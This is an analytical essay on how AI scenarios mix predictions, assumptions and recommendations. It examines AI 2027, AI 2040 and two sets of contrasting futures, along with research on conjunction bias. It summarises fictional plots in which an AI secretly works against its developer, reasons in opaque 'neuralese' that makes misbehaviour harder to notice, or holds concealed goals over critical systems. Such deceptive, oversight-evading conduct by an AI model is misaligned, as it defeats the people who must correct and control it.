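# How AI scenarios should separate forecasts, recommendations and stress tests

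## What can a scenario about AI be claiming?

An AI scenario is a connected, dated account of how artificial intelligence might develop and what people might do about it. People first wrote scenarios about other subjects. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, wrote scenarios of nuclear conflict during the Cold War. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reports that he is usually credited with borrowing the word from the film industry. Shell and General Electric began using scenarios at the end of the 1960s, according to *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008). Computer scientists took them up much later. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies.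 Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, 20 of them from 2022 or later.

Suppose an AI scenario contains the sentence "In 2029 two governments agree to pause training." Training is the long computation that produces a new AI model. The sentence is a prediction if the author expects this to happen, an assumption if the author has no view on whether it will happen and included it to work out what would follow, and a proposal if the author wrote the story to persuade the two governments to do it. The wording is the same in each case, because a story told in the present tense leaves out the words "will", "suppose" and "should" that would mark the difference in ordinary speech.

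Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is how the speaker intends it to be taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A hearer can usually tell which from the speaker's tone and position. Someone who reads a scenario online, perhaps only one paragraph in a screenshot, has far fewer clues.

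The force of a claim determines what would count as a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If the man comes home with margarine and both lists have "butter" on them, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopper's list is fine and his mistake was in what he bought. Similarly, if the 2029 pause doesn't come, an author who expected it was wrong, as the detective was. An author who urged it may have given good advice that two governments ignored. An author who only assumed it made no mistake on that point, but could still be wrong about what would follow from a pause.

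### Sorting scenarios by the question behind them

The definition of "scenario" doesn't settle which of these an author is doing. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tried to end the arguments over the word by collecting existing definitions and combining their common parts. They define a scenario as a story about the future that refers to outside forces, is possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A single story about AI fails the last condition. Even a story that meets every condition could describe what its author expects, supposes or wants, since any of these can be plausible.

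Researchers in futures studies, the field that studies methods for thinking about the future, have sorted scenarios by purpose. The most useful scheme here comes from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006), which sorts scenarios by what their users need to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a target. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, but they keep the broad sense because so many practitioners use the word that way.

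Each category divides into two types, making six in all. Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios* sets out the guiding question for each type, and the 2029 pause can appear in all six.

| Category | Type | Guiding question | How the 2029 pause might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likeliest development unfolds? | The author thinks a pause is where events are heading |
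| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | The pause is the specified event, and the author works out the next few years |
| Explorative | External | What can happen to things outside the user's control? | A chip maker prepares for futures with a pause and futures without one |
| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | One government considers the different ways its offer of a pause could turn out |
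| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach a target by adjusting present arrangements? | Existing regulators run the pause as a step towards safer AI |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach a target when present structures stand in the way? | The governments must first build a treaty body that does not exist |

Forecasters call the what-if type a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what follows if a stated event or decision happens first. Its author need not think the event likely. Goeminne and Mutombo describe a what-if study as a group of forecasts that diverge at the specified event, none of them necessarily the most probable. The usual method for transforming scenarios is backcasting, which means starting from a chosen future and working back to the steps it requires.

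Whether a scenario is external or strategic depends on who is reading, because a factor is external if the reader cannot control it. An international pause is external for a hospital planning its software purchases, but it is a decision for either of the two governments. This is a reason for authors to say whom they are writing for.

Goeminne and Mutombo admit that explorative scenarios are also hard to tell from what-if scenarios. As a rough guide, they say that explorative studies look further ahead and describe futures that differ in structure rather than in one event. An AI example is the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, which varies whether AI-automated research speeds up progress and whether a single actor dominates development. This yields five core scenarios with two paths each, so ten endings. They cannot all come true, and it would be a misreading to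 treat any one of them as the Centre's prediction. Team PA's *Scenarios Overview*, written for a set of scenarios meant to start strategic discussions, describes scenarios of this kind as concerning what could happen, as opposed to what will or should happen.

Van Notten and colleagues proposed a simpler distinction in 2003, between descriptive and normative scenarios. Crawford explains in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* that descriptive scenarios set out possible futures regardless of whether anyone would want them, while normative ones build in the values and interests of the people who make them. This separates proposing a pause from describing one, but the scheme of Börjeson and colleagues is better for separating predicting a pause from assuming one, since an author can do either without wanting a pause.

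"Normative" is also ambiguous. Crawford compared eight typologies and found that the word had several meanings. In van Notten's scheme it covers scenarios with probable or preferred outcomes, while in Börjeson's it concerns the path to a specific target. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "normative scenario" alone which meaning an author intends.

Kosow and Gaßner argue that every scenario is at least implicitly normative, because someone must choose which factors matter and which to leave out, and those choices rest on values. This seems right, since a forecaster who gives three pages to a pause and none to job losses has made a judgement about what deserves attention. But writing about an event is different from urging it, and only someone who urges it has to answer the objection that it would do harm. The distinction between descriptive and normative scenarios therefore still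 holds, though calling a scenario "descriptive" does not mean its author had no opinions.

Hughes reviewed thirteen typologies and found that researchers had not agreed on one, although the division into possible, probable and preferable futures recurred. It is more practical to judge a scenario by asking what would make it a failure.

### What would make each kind fail

A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, with a stated or implied probability. It fails if it is inaccurate. Aalto University's teaching material *Scenarios* treats forecasts as a specialised category because they put a premium on accuracy. The quality of a forecast doesn't depend on whether the future it describes is desirable, so an accurate forecast of a catastrophe is a good forecast.

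A recommended scenario shows what its authors think should happen, whether or not they expect it. AI Futures Project, for example, presents *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Such a scenario fails if its plan is unworkable or harmful. A pause might be impossible to verify, or it might hand the lead to a third country with worse intentions. Goeminne and Mutombo, citing Godet and Roubelat, note that we can imagine every future we desire but could bring about only some of them given the constraints. A recommended scenario has to describe a future that is both desirable and achievable. If the two governments never try the pause, that alone does not show that it was bad advice. But if they refused for a reason that the authors should have foreseen and that no government could have overcome, the plan was unworkable from the start.

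A stress test puts a plan or institution under chosen hard conditions to find where it fails. Neither Börjeson's scheme nor van Notten's distinction has a separate place for it. The nearest thing is the external scenario, which planners use to look for strategies that would survive several different futures. Aalto University describes stress-testing scenarios as exploring what happens if trends stall, reverse or collide. A ministry might, for example, test its plan for inspecting data centres against a 2029 pause in which one side cheats. The test fails if it misses a weakness that a better exercise would have found, such as inspectors having no right to enter leased buildings, and a real pause then collapses because of it. The test can be useful even if a pause in 2029 is improbable. There is presumably some limit, since a weakness that shows up only under absurd conditions may not be worth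 the money to fix, but the conditions can be well short of likely.

Exploratory scenarios show what could happen and usually come as a contrasting set. Unlike other kinds of scenario, they fail when the set leaves out a development that its users needed to prepare for.

### Labels for steps as well as documents

So far each document has had one purpose. Real ones rarely do. Börjeson and colleagues note that a single study can contain several types, and Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be hybrids, citing the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combine all three modes. In crisis management, where people use scenarios to test readiness, to forecast and to train staff, Berggren and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling scenario terminology*, connect this flexibility with inconsistent documentation. A label on the cover is therefore not enough. Here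 is an invented scenario in four sentences:

> By 2028 the largest AI companies train their models with several times the computing power they use now. In autumn 2028 an AI system shuts down part of a national power grid. In 2029 two governments agree to pause training. Their ministers sign the agreement in Geneva, in the rain.

Suppose the author is recommending the pause. The growth in computing power is a predicted step, which the author expects and would be embarrassed about if it did not happen. The blackout is an assumed step, which the author takes as given for the sake of the exercise. The agreement is an advocated step, which the author urges someone to bring about. Geneva and the rain are illustrative details, which make the scene concrete but which the author would not defend as likely.

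The labels help a critic see which objections apply to each step. Evidence that chip supplies are about to run short counts against the predicted step. Evidence that such blackouts are rare does not count against the assumed step, but a critic can fairly ask how much depends on it. If the governments agree only because the blackout frightened them, the blackout is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the conclusion would change if it failed, and the author has shown at most what to do after a disaster. To dispute the advocated step, the critic must argue that a pause would not work or would make things worse. The rain is incidental detail and does not need to be challenged.

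Illustrative details can concern more important things than the weather. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story-form forecast AI 2027, said in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 50, 2026) that the team had to pick specific goals for its fictional AI, though he put the probability of those particular goals at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

Each label describes how the author uses an event, so the same event can have different labels for different audiences. If our author is advising both governments, they advocate the agreement to both. If they are advising only one, they advocate that government's offer but must predict or assume the other's acceptance. This is easy to miss in a recommended scenario, where a rival's cooperation can look like part of the plan. An author can also both expect and want an event, in which case it has two labels and must meet both standards.

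### The chance of a step, and its chance given an earlier one

Each step that a scenario predicts has a probability, even if the author never writes it down, and most steps depend on earlier ones. The unconditional probability of a step is the chance that it happens across all the ways the future could go. Its conditional probability is the chance that it happens given that some other event has happened first.

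Say that the author puts the chance of the 2029 pause at 10 percent. If the pause happens, the author sees a 70 percent chance that nobody has built superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by 2035. If it doesn't happen, the author puts that chance at 30 percent. The chance that the pause happens and superintelligence is still absent in 2035 is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, or 7 percent. The chance that superintelligence is absent in 2035 by any route adds the futures without a pause: 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.34, or 34 percent. Going the other way, one recovers the conditional figure by dividing the chance of both events by the chance of the condition:

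P(absent | pause) = P(pause and absent) / P(pause) = 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70

Someone who writes a what-if scenario that starts from the pause is claiming a 70 percent chance that superintelligence will not arrive by 2035 if the pause happens, but is making no claim about the 10 percent chance of the pause itself. A reader who concludes that superintelligence will probably not arrive by 2035 has mistaken this conditional probability for the unconditional one, which is 34 percent. Of those 34 points, 27 come from futures in which the two governments never agree to a pause.

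## How do recent AI scenarios say what is predicted, assumed and advocated?

This section compares four recent projects. The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation. The Centre for Future Generations and the British government's science office each wrote a set of contrasting futures without presenting any of them as a prediction. An international agreement to restrain AI, much like the invented 2029 pause, comes up in all four, which makes it useful for comparing them.

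### AI 2027: a forecast with two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By spring 2027 its systems outperform the best human programmers, and China has stolen one of them. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives hears the case for stopping. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

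AI 2027 states in its introduction that it is a best guess, that its goal is "predictive accuracy", and that it is not a recommendation. The writing process it describes fits that aim. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it all again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, so this was not backcasting.

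"Best guess" needs explaining here, because 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. The modal year is the single most likely one, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less has 2027 as the mode, yet thinks it 85 percent likely that AGI will not arrive that year. Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese firm TIMEWELL reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a detailed guide to the later scenario, that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the team finished *AI 2027*, and that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

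During 2027, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The authors describe that pace as roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so progress that takes about a year in the story could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Their model of this period assumes that superhuman programming arrives in March 2027. The story's date for superintelligence, December 2027, therefore combines an estimate of the most likely year with a median estimate of the pace, and it is earlier than any author's median for AGI.

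AI 2027 notes twice that its forecast is becoming less certain. The first note comes at the end of 2026. Up to that point, the authors rely heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research, and they consider the results much less predictable. The second note comes in October 2027, when they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than people. They compare this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, and add that they are not particularly attached to this version of events. The story itself keeps the same confident present tense throughout, so the prose doesn't show where confidence drops.

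A panel of key figures beside the story puts AI's power use in 2026 at 38 gigawatts worldwide and 2.5 percent of American power capacity, and OpenBrain's revenue at $35 billion. These are the easiest predictions to find and check, though each is a single number without a range. Anyone checking the revenue figure must first decide which real company stands in for OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling anyone out. The story puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it.

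Expandable boxes in the story summarise longer supplements, which explain the reasoning on timelines, on the speed of progress after superhuman programming, and on what goals AIs might have. One box begins with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of coding tasks AI can handle. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps accelerating, by March 2027 AI should succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Readers can see which evidence supports this step and what would undermine it. According to a note added in July 2025, updates to the forecast had pushed its median back by a year and a half, but the story kept its dates.

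Some boxes in AI 2027 cover single events. The box on China's theft of the model Agent-2 uses "think" for the claim that Chinese spies would have had access to OpenBrain for years by then. It uses "imagine" for the method, in which about 25 servers each leak around 4 percent of the model. The change of verb, deliberate or not, separates a predicted step from an illustrative detail. AI 2027 labels Agent-4's goals more openly, as one specific hypothesis.

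The best-labelled claim in *AI 2027* is that in early 2027 OpenBrain's AIs stop reasoning in readable text and start passing streams of internal numbers, called "neuralese", to themselves. *AI 2027* forecasts that this will be worthwhile by April 2027, and suggests that if it isn't, other developments would have much the same effect, such as AIs thinking in artificial languages. It also concedes that AIs might go on reasoning in mostly honest English, in which case misbehaviour would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This shows that the step is both a prediction and an assumption on which the story depends.

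A box just before the branch is headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". It explains that the authors first wrote the race ending, following what seemed most plausible, and then asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore what they judged the likeliest route to a chosen outcome, not a forecast of what would follow a decision to slow down. If slowing down at that point kept humans in control only one time in five, the ending would still show the success. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likens it to a "hail mary pass" that shows only that things could in theory turn out well.

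*AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing but says it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. So it explicitly approves of one decision in the slowdown ending, and readers have to guess about most of the others. The status of that ending has also changed. On the *AI 2040* front page, AI Futures Project says it predicted in *AI 2027* that the race would result in either extinction or irreversible concentration of power, which seems to treat both endings as forecasts.

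In the story's August 2027, American diplomats consider what an AI arms-control treaty with China might look like. China is interested, but its overtures "lead nowhere". Because the document aims at predictive accuracy, this is a prediction that the two governments will fail to make a deal in time.

### AI 2040: a recommendation with forecasts inside it

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project called *AI 2027* "descriptive" and said that its next scenario would be "prescriptive", showing roughly how the US government should act as AI takes off. The team chose to tell a story instead of just listing policies partly because, it argued, many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. It calls this test scenario scrutiny. *AI 2040* is thus meant both to recommend a plan and to stress-test it.

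The scenario came out in July 2026, and Hamamoto's guide goes through it chapter by chapter. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and in 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes cooperation to China, which accepts. The two countries declare their large holdings of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, and most of the world joins them. Research resumes in 2030, provided nearly all of it is open to view. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the participating countries hold it there while they work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the limits, people hand over more institutions to AIs, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

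On the front page, the AI Futures Project says that it recommends implementing Plan A but doesn't expect this to happen, while "the *subsequent effects depicted* are predictions". The later chapters are therefore a conditional forecast, which can be proved wrong only if governments adopt the plan. The forecast includes some startling claims, such as economic growth of about 50 percent in 2032 alone.

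Recommendations are hard to separate from predictions in Plan A because governments are still carrying out the plan eleven years after the deal. They hold AI at the level of top experts, pay citizens a dividend from fees on computing power and robots, and eventually relax the limits. These steps come late enough to count as effects of the deal, but governments choose them, so they look like part of its implementation. A reader can be confident that the 2029 proposal is recommended and economic growth is predicted, but has to guess about the dividend.

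The scenario also assumes that the plan succeeds. The team writes that it works, imperfectly and only just in time. Hamamoto reports that the authors put the chance of the plan happening at all between 3 and 15 percent, and that Lifland gives a serious attempt at it a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. So the happy ending is not simply what Lifland expects if the plan is adopted.

Shorter descriptions leave out some of this. The team's link preview text calls the scenario "a detailed forecast and recommendation" without explaining which parts are forecast and which are recommendation.

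The dates are assumptions. The team thinks that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and writes that it picked one timeline because a concrete scenario needs one. Hamamoto explains that 2030 became the default year because, when the project began, Larsen put roughly even odds on AI taking over all AI research by then. The earlier scenario used 2027, which was Kokotajlo's even-odds year. Using a different author's estimate for each scenario lets the two together cover more of the team's uncertainty about timing.

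A critic who thinks 2029 is the wrong year for a deal has therefore not found an error unless the plan depends on that schedule, which it might. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had about an even chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, before the story's deal begins.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style and contributed some writing to *AI 2040*, explains another convention in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes thwarting America when they have an incentive to. This clarifies the status of the 2029 agreement better than the front page does. The team advocates the American proposal but has to argue that China would accept it. Its argument is that China also worries that things are moving too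 fast and, because it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Alexander reports that the team considers acceptance plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely.

The convention also leaves out some hard questions. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that the team expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies but does not pursue the matter, because it assumes that the United States acts well. This is a fair choice in a recommendation to the US government. But for an American campaigner trying to get the plan adopted, the difficult part is getting the government to act well, which the plan assumes.

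America doesn't always act wisely in the story either. Its 2027 law achieves little, so it seems to start acting wisely only in 2029. In 2032 each American adult receives a dividend of $45,000, while people elsewhere get $1,200 on average. America could presumably have pushed for them to get more. Hamamoto says that the authors call this gap "a concession to political reality" and don't consider it fair. Without that remark, a reader applying Alexander's rule would think the authors want the gap.

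Alexander treats even the year in the scenario's title as loose. People hand over final authority to AIs in 2040, and Alexander says the rapid climb to superintelligence follows soon afterwards "just for narrative flow". If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that it was safe, Alexander would let them wait. Mowshowitz adds that the authors would prefer a slower handover. The team has not officially endorsed Alexander's post, but if this reading is right, the most prominent date in the scenario is an illustrative detail.

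The team put much of its more detailed labelling in supplements. One of them, "Plan A Assumptions", is unusually clear about what its argument depends on. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen argues there that building more data centres during the deal is a good idea only if three conditions hold. First, fast growth must bring big benefits, which depends on secret AI projects being a serious danger. Second, inspectors must be able to verify what data centres are doing. Third, "mutually assured compute destruction" must work. Under this arrangement, each side builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, so that both would lose them if the deal collapsed.

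In a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member welcomes scenarios that vary anything in that supplement. According to Hamamoto, the team concedes in its FAQ that even a good implementation would carry "significant existential risk", meaning a risk of extinction or permanent ruin.

Readers who want the team's forecast of what will happen have to leave the main story. The website offers four other plans at the 2029 fork. Each of the five authors who gave odds thought the most likely was Plan D, a race at nearly full speed. The team calls Plan C, in which the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". For the conclusions, the team refers readers to the endings of *AI 2027*: the race ending for Plan D and the slowdown ending for Plan C.

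### Two sets of futures without odds

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in a project of the Centre for Future Generations, present five scenarios to clarify assumptions instead of predicting a single outcome. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine yes-or-no ones. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, establish a binding framework to restrict the most powerful models. The team neither predicts nor urges such an agreement. The nine factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types before settling on the final five scenarios.

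Only some of these reasons for discarding a combination are forecasts. The team left out an arms race without automated AI research because it considered one unrealistic, which is a small forecast. It also left out a future in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. The Centre for Future Generations explains that this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. How many scenarios involve misuse therefore reflects the team's priorities and is no guide to how likely misuse is. The explanation is on a separate methodology page, although each scenario has its own section of assumptions.

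The main official set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates an earlier British set. The office scores each of five futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, loss of jobs, and global cooperation. The futures range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The office says that the scenarios are not predictions, that estimating their likelihood was outside its scope, and that they include no policy intervention by the UK government.

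The scenarios leave out British policy so that departments can add their own and see what changes. This affects how to read the grimmer passages, such as the one in Take-Off where AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems. Read as a test, that passage gives British ministers a problem to solve, whereas a forecast would imply that they did nothing to stop it.

The disclaimer does not cover everything in the document. The key findings include forecasts that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that a few companies will go on dominating the most advanced AI. The scenarios also contain less obvious forecasts. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, and in the two scenarios with that score, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Departments that plan only with this set will never consider a future in which AI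 does not write nearly all code by then. Users will treat a feature shared by every scenario in a contrasting set as a prediction, despite any disclaimer in the foreword.

None of the office's scenarios includes an agreement to stop training, as in Plan A. At the top of its scale for global cooperation, nations agree on shared standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. An agreement to stop training appears to lie beyond that point, although the office says that the ends of the scale are not absolute limits. The office is more explicit about adoption. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will spread further, but it warns that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could break that link and leave more people in work.

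### Where the labels are

| Scenario | Label on the whole | Labels on parts | Labels on single steps | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecast | Notices of growing uncertainty; disclaimer on the slowdown ending | Some, in boxes beside the story | China's overtures fail, as a prediction |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation | Adoption recommended, effects predicted | Some, in remarks and supplements | US proposal advocated, Chinese acceptance judged plausible |
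| Centre for Future Generations | Not predictive | A section of assumptions for each scenario | The nine defining factors | One of the nine factors |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Not predictions | Scores on six uncertainties; stated limitations | A few general assumptions | Shared standards at most |

All four projects label their scenarios as a whole, and those labels are mostly accurate. Labeling the parts separately works well where the boundaries between them are clear. *AI 2027* has clear boundaries at the end of 2026 and at the point where the story branches, so a reader can tell which side of each an event falls on. The parts of *AI 2040* are harder to label because the boundary is between what governments do and what results, and the two alternate for more than a decade.

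Scenarios are least consistent about saying whether individual steps are predicted, assumed or advocated. Kokotajlo and colleagues provide the most explanation alongside their story, but mainly for technical events. They explain how China might copy a file in far more detail than why its overtures fail. Mowshowitz reports that many people had struggled to tell which parts of *AI 2040* are aspirational and which are realistic, and that Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that shows this.

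## What goes wrong when readers mistake one kind of scenario for another?

Readers who can't tell which steps of a scenario are predictions have to judge for themselves how likely each step is, often with little information besides the story. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that stories are a poor guide to likelihood. Detail makes events easier to picture, and people sometimes treat that ease as evidence that the events will happen.

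### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than a vague one

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the pair and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone (these are geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme answers). Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

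The same forecasters put the probability of a large drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but put the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 percent. Students estimated a 2.2 percent chance of a flood that drowned over a thousand people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1 percent chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, their estimate was too low, and the extra detail led the other group to consider a real possibility. The gap between the averages is also only about one step on the nine-point scale people used, where 0.1 and 0.5 percent were neighbouring options. Still, the group asked about both events gave the higher estimate,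 even though that outcome was the more demanding one, and many of these forecasters used scenarios in their work.

Tversky and Kahneman explain that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. They tested the role of the causal link with a question about a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29 percent. AI scenarios contain many such causal links. A reader persuaded that a blackout would frighten two governments into a pause may conclude that a pause is likely, even if the author only assumed the blackout.

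Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios can make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. For a plan to succeed, a series of steps that each look likely must all go right, and the plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. A scenario can describe every step but only a few of the possible failures. This is a particular problem for a recommended scenario such as *AI 2040*, which describes one way the plan could work. Readers can check each step, find it reasonable, and end up much more confident in the plan than its authors are.

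Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even without a causal story. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some of them to explain the victory as well made no difference. The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record were no different.

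Later work has narrowed these findings. In the best-known conjunction problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and tend to rate her likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. Asked about 100 people like Linda, one group estimated that about 10 were bank tellers, and another that about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The error disappeared for James, the rebellious son of artists, with estimates of about 18 Republicans and 15 who were both Republicans and artists. So whether people commit the fallacy depends on the material, and a personality sketch is quite different from a forecast about governments.

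The evidence on imagination is also mixed. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) asked some people to imagine living through a future flood or spell of extreme temperatures, and others to think about such events in general terms. Imagining a personal episode did not raise perceived risk, and their earlier experiment on terrorist attacks had found no effect either. In their pilot survey, tourists who found a climate event easier to imagine tended to think it more probable, but that may be because people find it easier to picture what they already expect.

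One explanation for the conflicting results is that imagination matters mainly when people have no firm view. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, asked people to picture everyday events, such as visiting a museum, happening to them in the next month. Picturing an event three times made their image of it more detailed, but it strengthened their belief that the event would happen only if they had been unsure at the start, not if they already expected it or had ruled it out. Participants were judging their own lives, which they know well. Few readers know much about the chance of a treaty on AI training, so a vivid scenario could sway them more, though nobody in this experiment read one.

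### Does a second scenario help?

Planners often write several scenarios so that users won't become too attached to one. The popularity of this practice makes its effectiveness seem clearer than it is.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised confidence in the forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with reading one. In contrast, MBA students in an earlier study by Paul Schoemaker gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, but that study had no control group. The two studies also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence from uncertainty, and someone can give a wide range of outcomes while feeling surer of the number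 in the middle.

In the largest test with working experts, overall confidence barely changed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next thirty years. At an ocean port, experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments and how sure they were, before seeing any scenario and again after discussing several. Average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 is certainty and 0.5 is a coin toss, although 198 of the 285 judgements changed.

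The judgements experts made after working through a single scenario are more worrying. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario within professional groups, and some experts changed their judgement of an investment after working through it. Where the group had found the investment wasteful in its scenario, 48 of 70 changes were against it, and where the group had found it useful, 39 of 62 were in its favour. The experts were asked what the agency should do over thirty years, and nobody had suggested that their assigned future was the likely one, so they seem to have let the result of a stress test alter their general advice. Those who had been certain beforehand were much less likely to change their judgement. There was no control group, so some changes may have been ordinary second thoughts, but that alone wouldn't explain why the changes tended to follow the scenario.

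In a workshop at a federal agency, comparing several scenarios led experts to recommend more flexible investments, which is one of the effects planners hope for. Before the comparison, 65 percent of their recommendations favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible way of investing. Afterwards, 50 percent did.

Contrasting scenarios can also make people's judgements more extreme. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best case or a worst case came true. Seeing a second, opposite scenario made their forecasts more extreme and made them more confident, though it should not have changed what they thought would follow from the first. People can also assign probability to each new scenario without lowering the probabilities of the others. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist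 who studies political forecasting, had experts explore possible futures for Canada, including its break-up. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account in *Mind Wide Open*, the average expert's probabilities for all the possibilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise and 158 percent after it. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and the open-minded specialists whom Tetlock otherwise found to be better forecasters did worst.

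*AI 2027* has two endings partly because the team worried that a single ending would make people think the authors were more confident than they were. Lifland gave this reason on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, and these experiments cast doubt on it. A second ending does show that the authors see more than one possibility, but it may not make readers less sure of what would happen in each. Readers who find both endings vivid could also easily forget the many futures that resemble neither.

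### A climate pathway becomes "business as usual"

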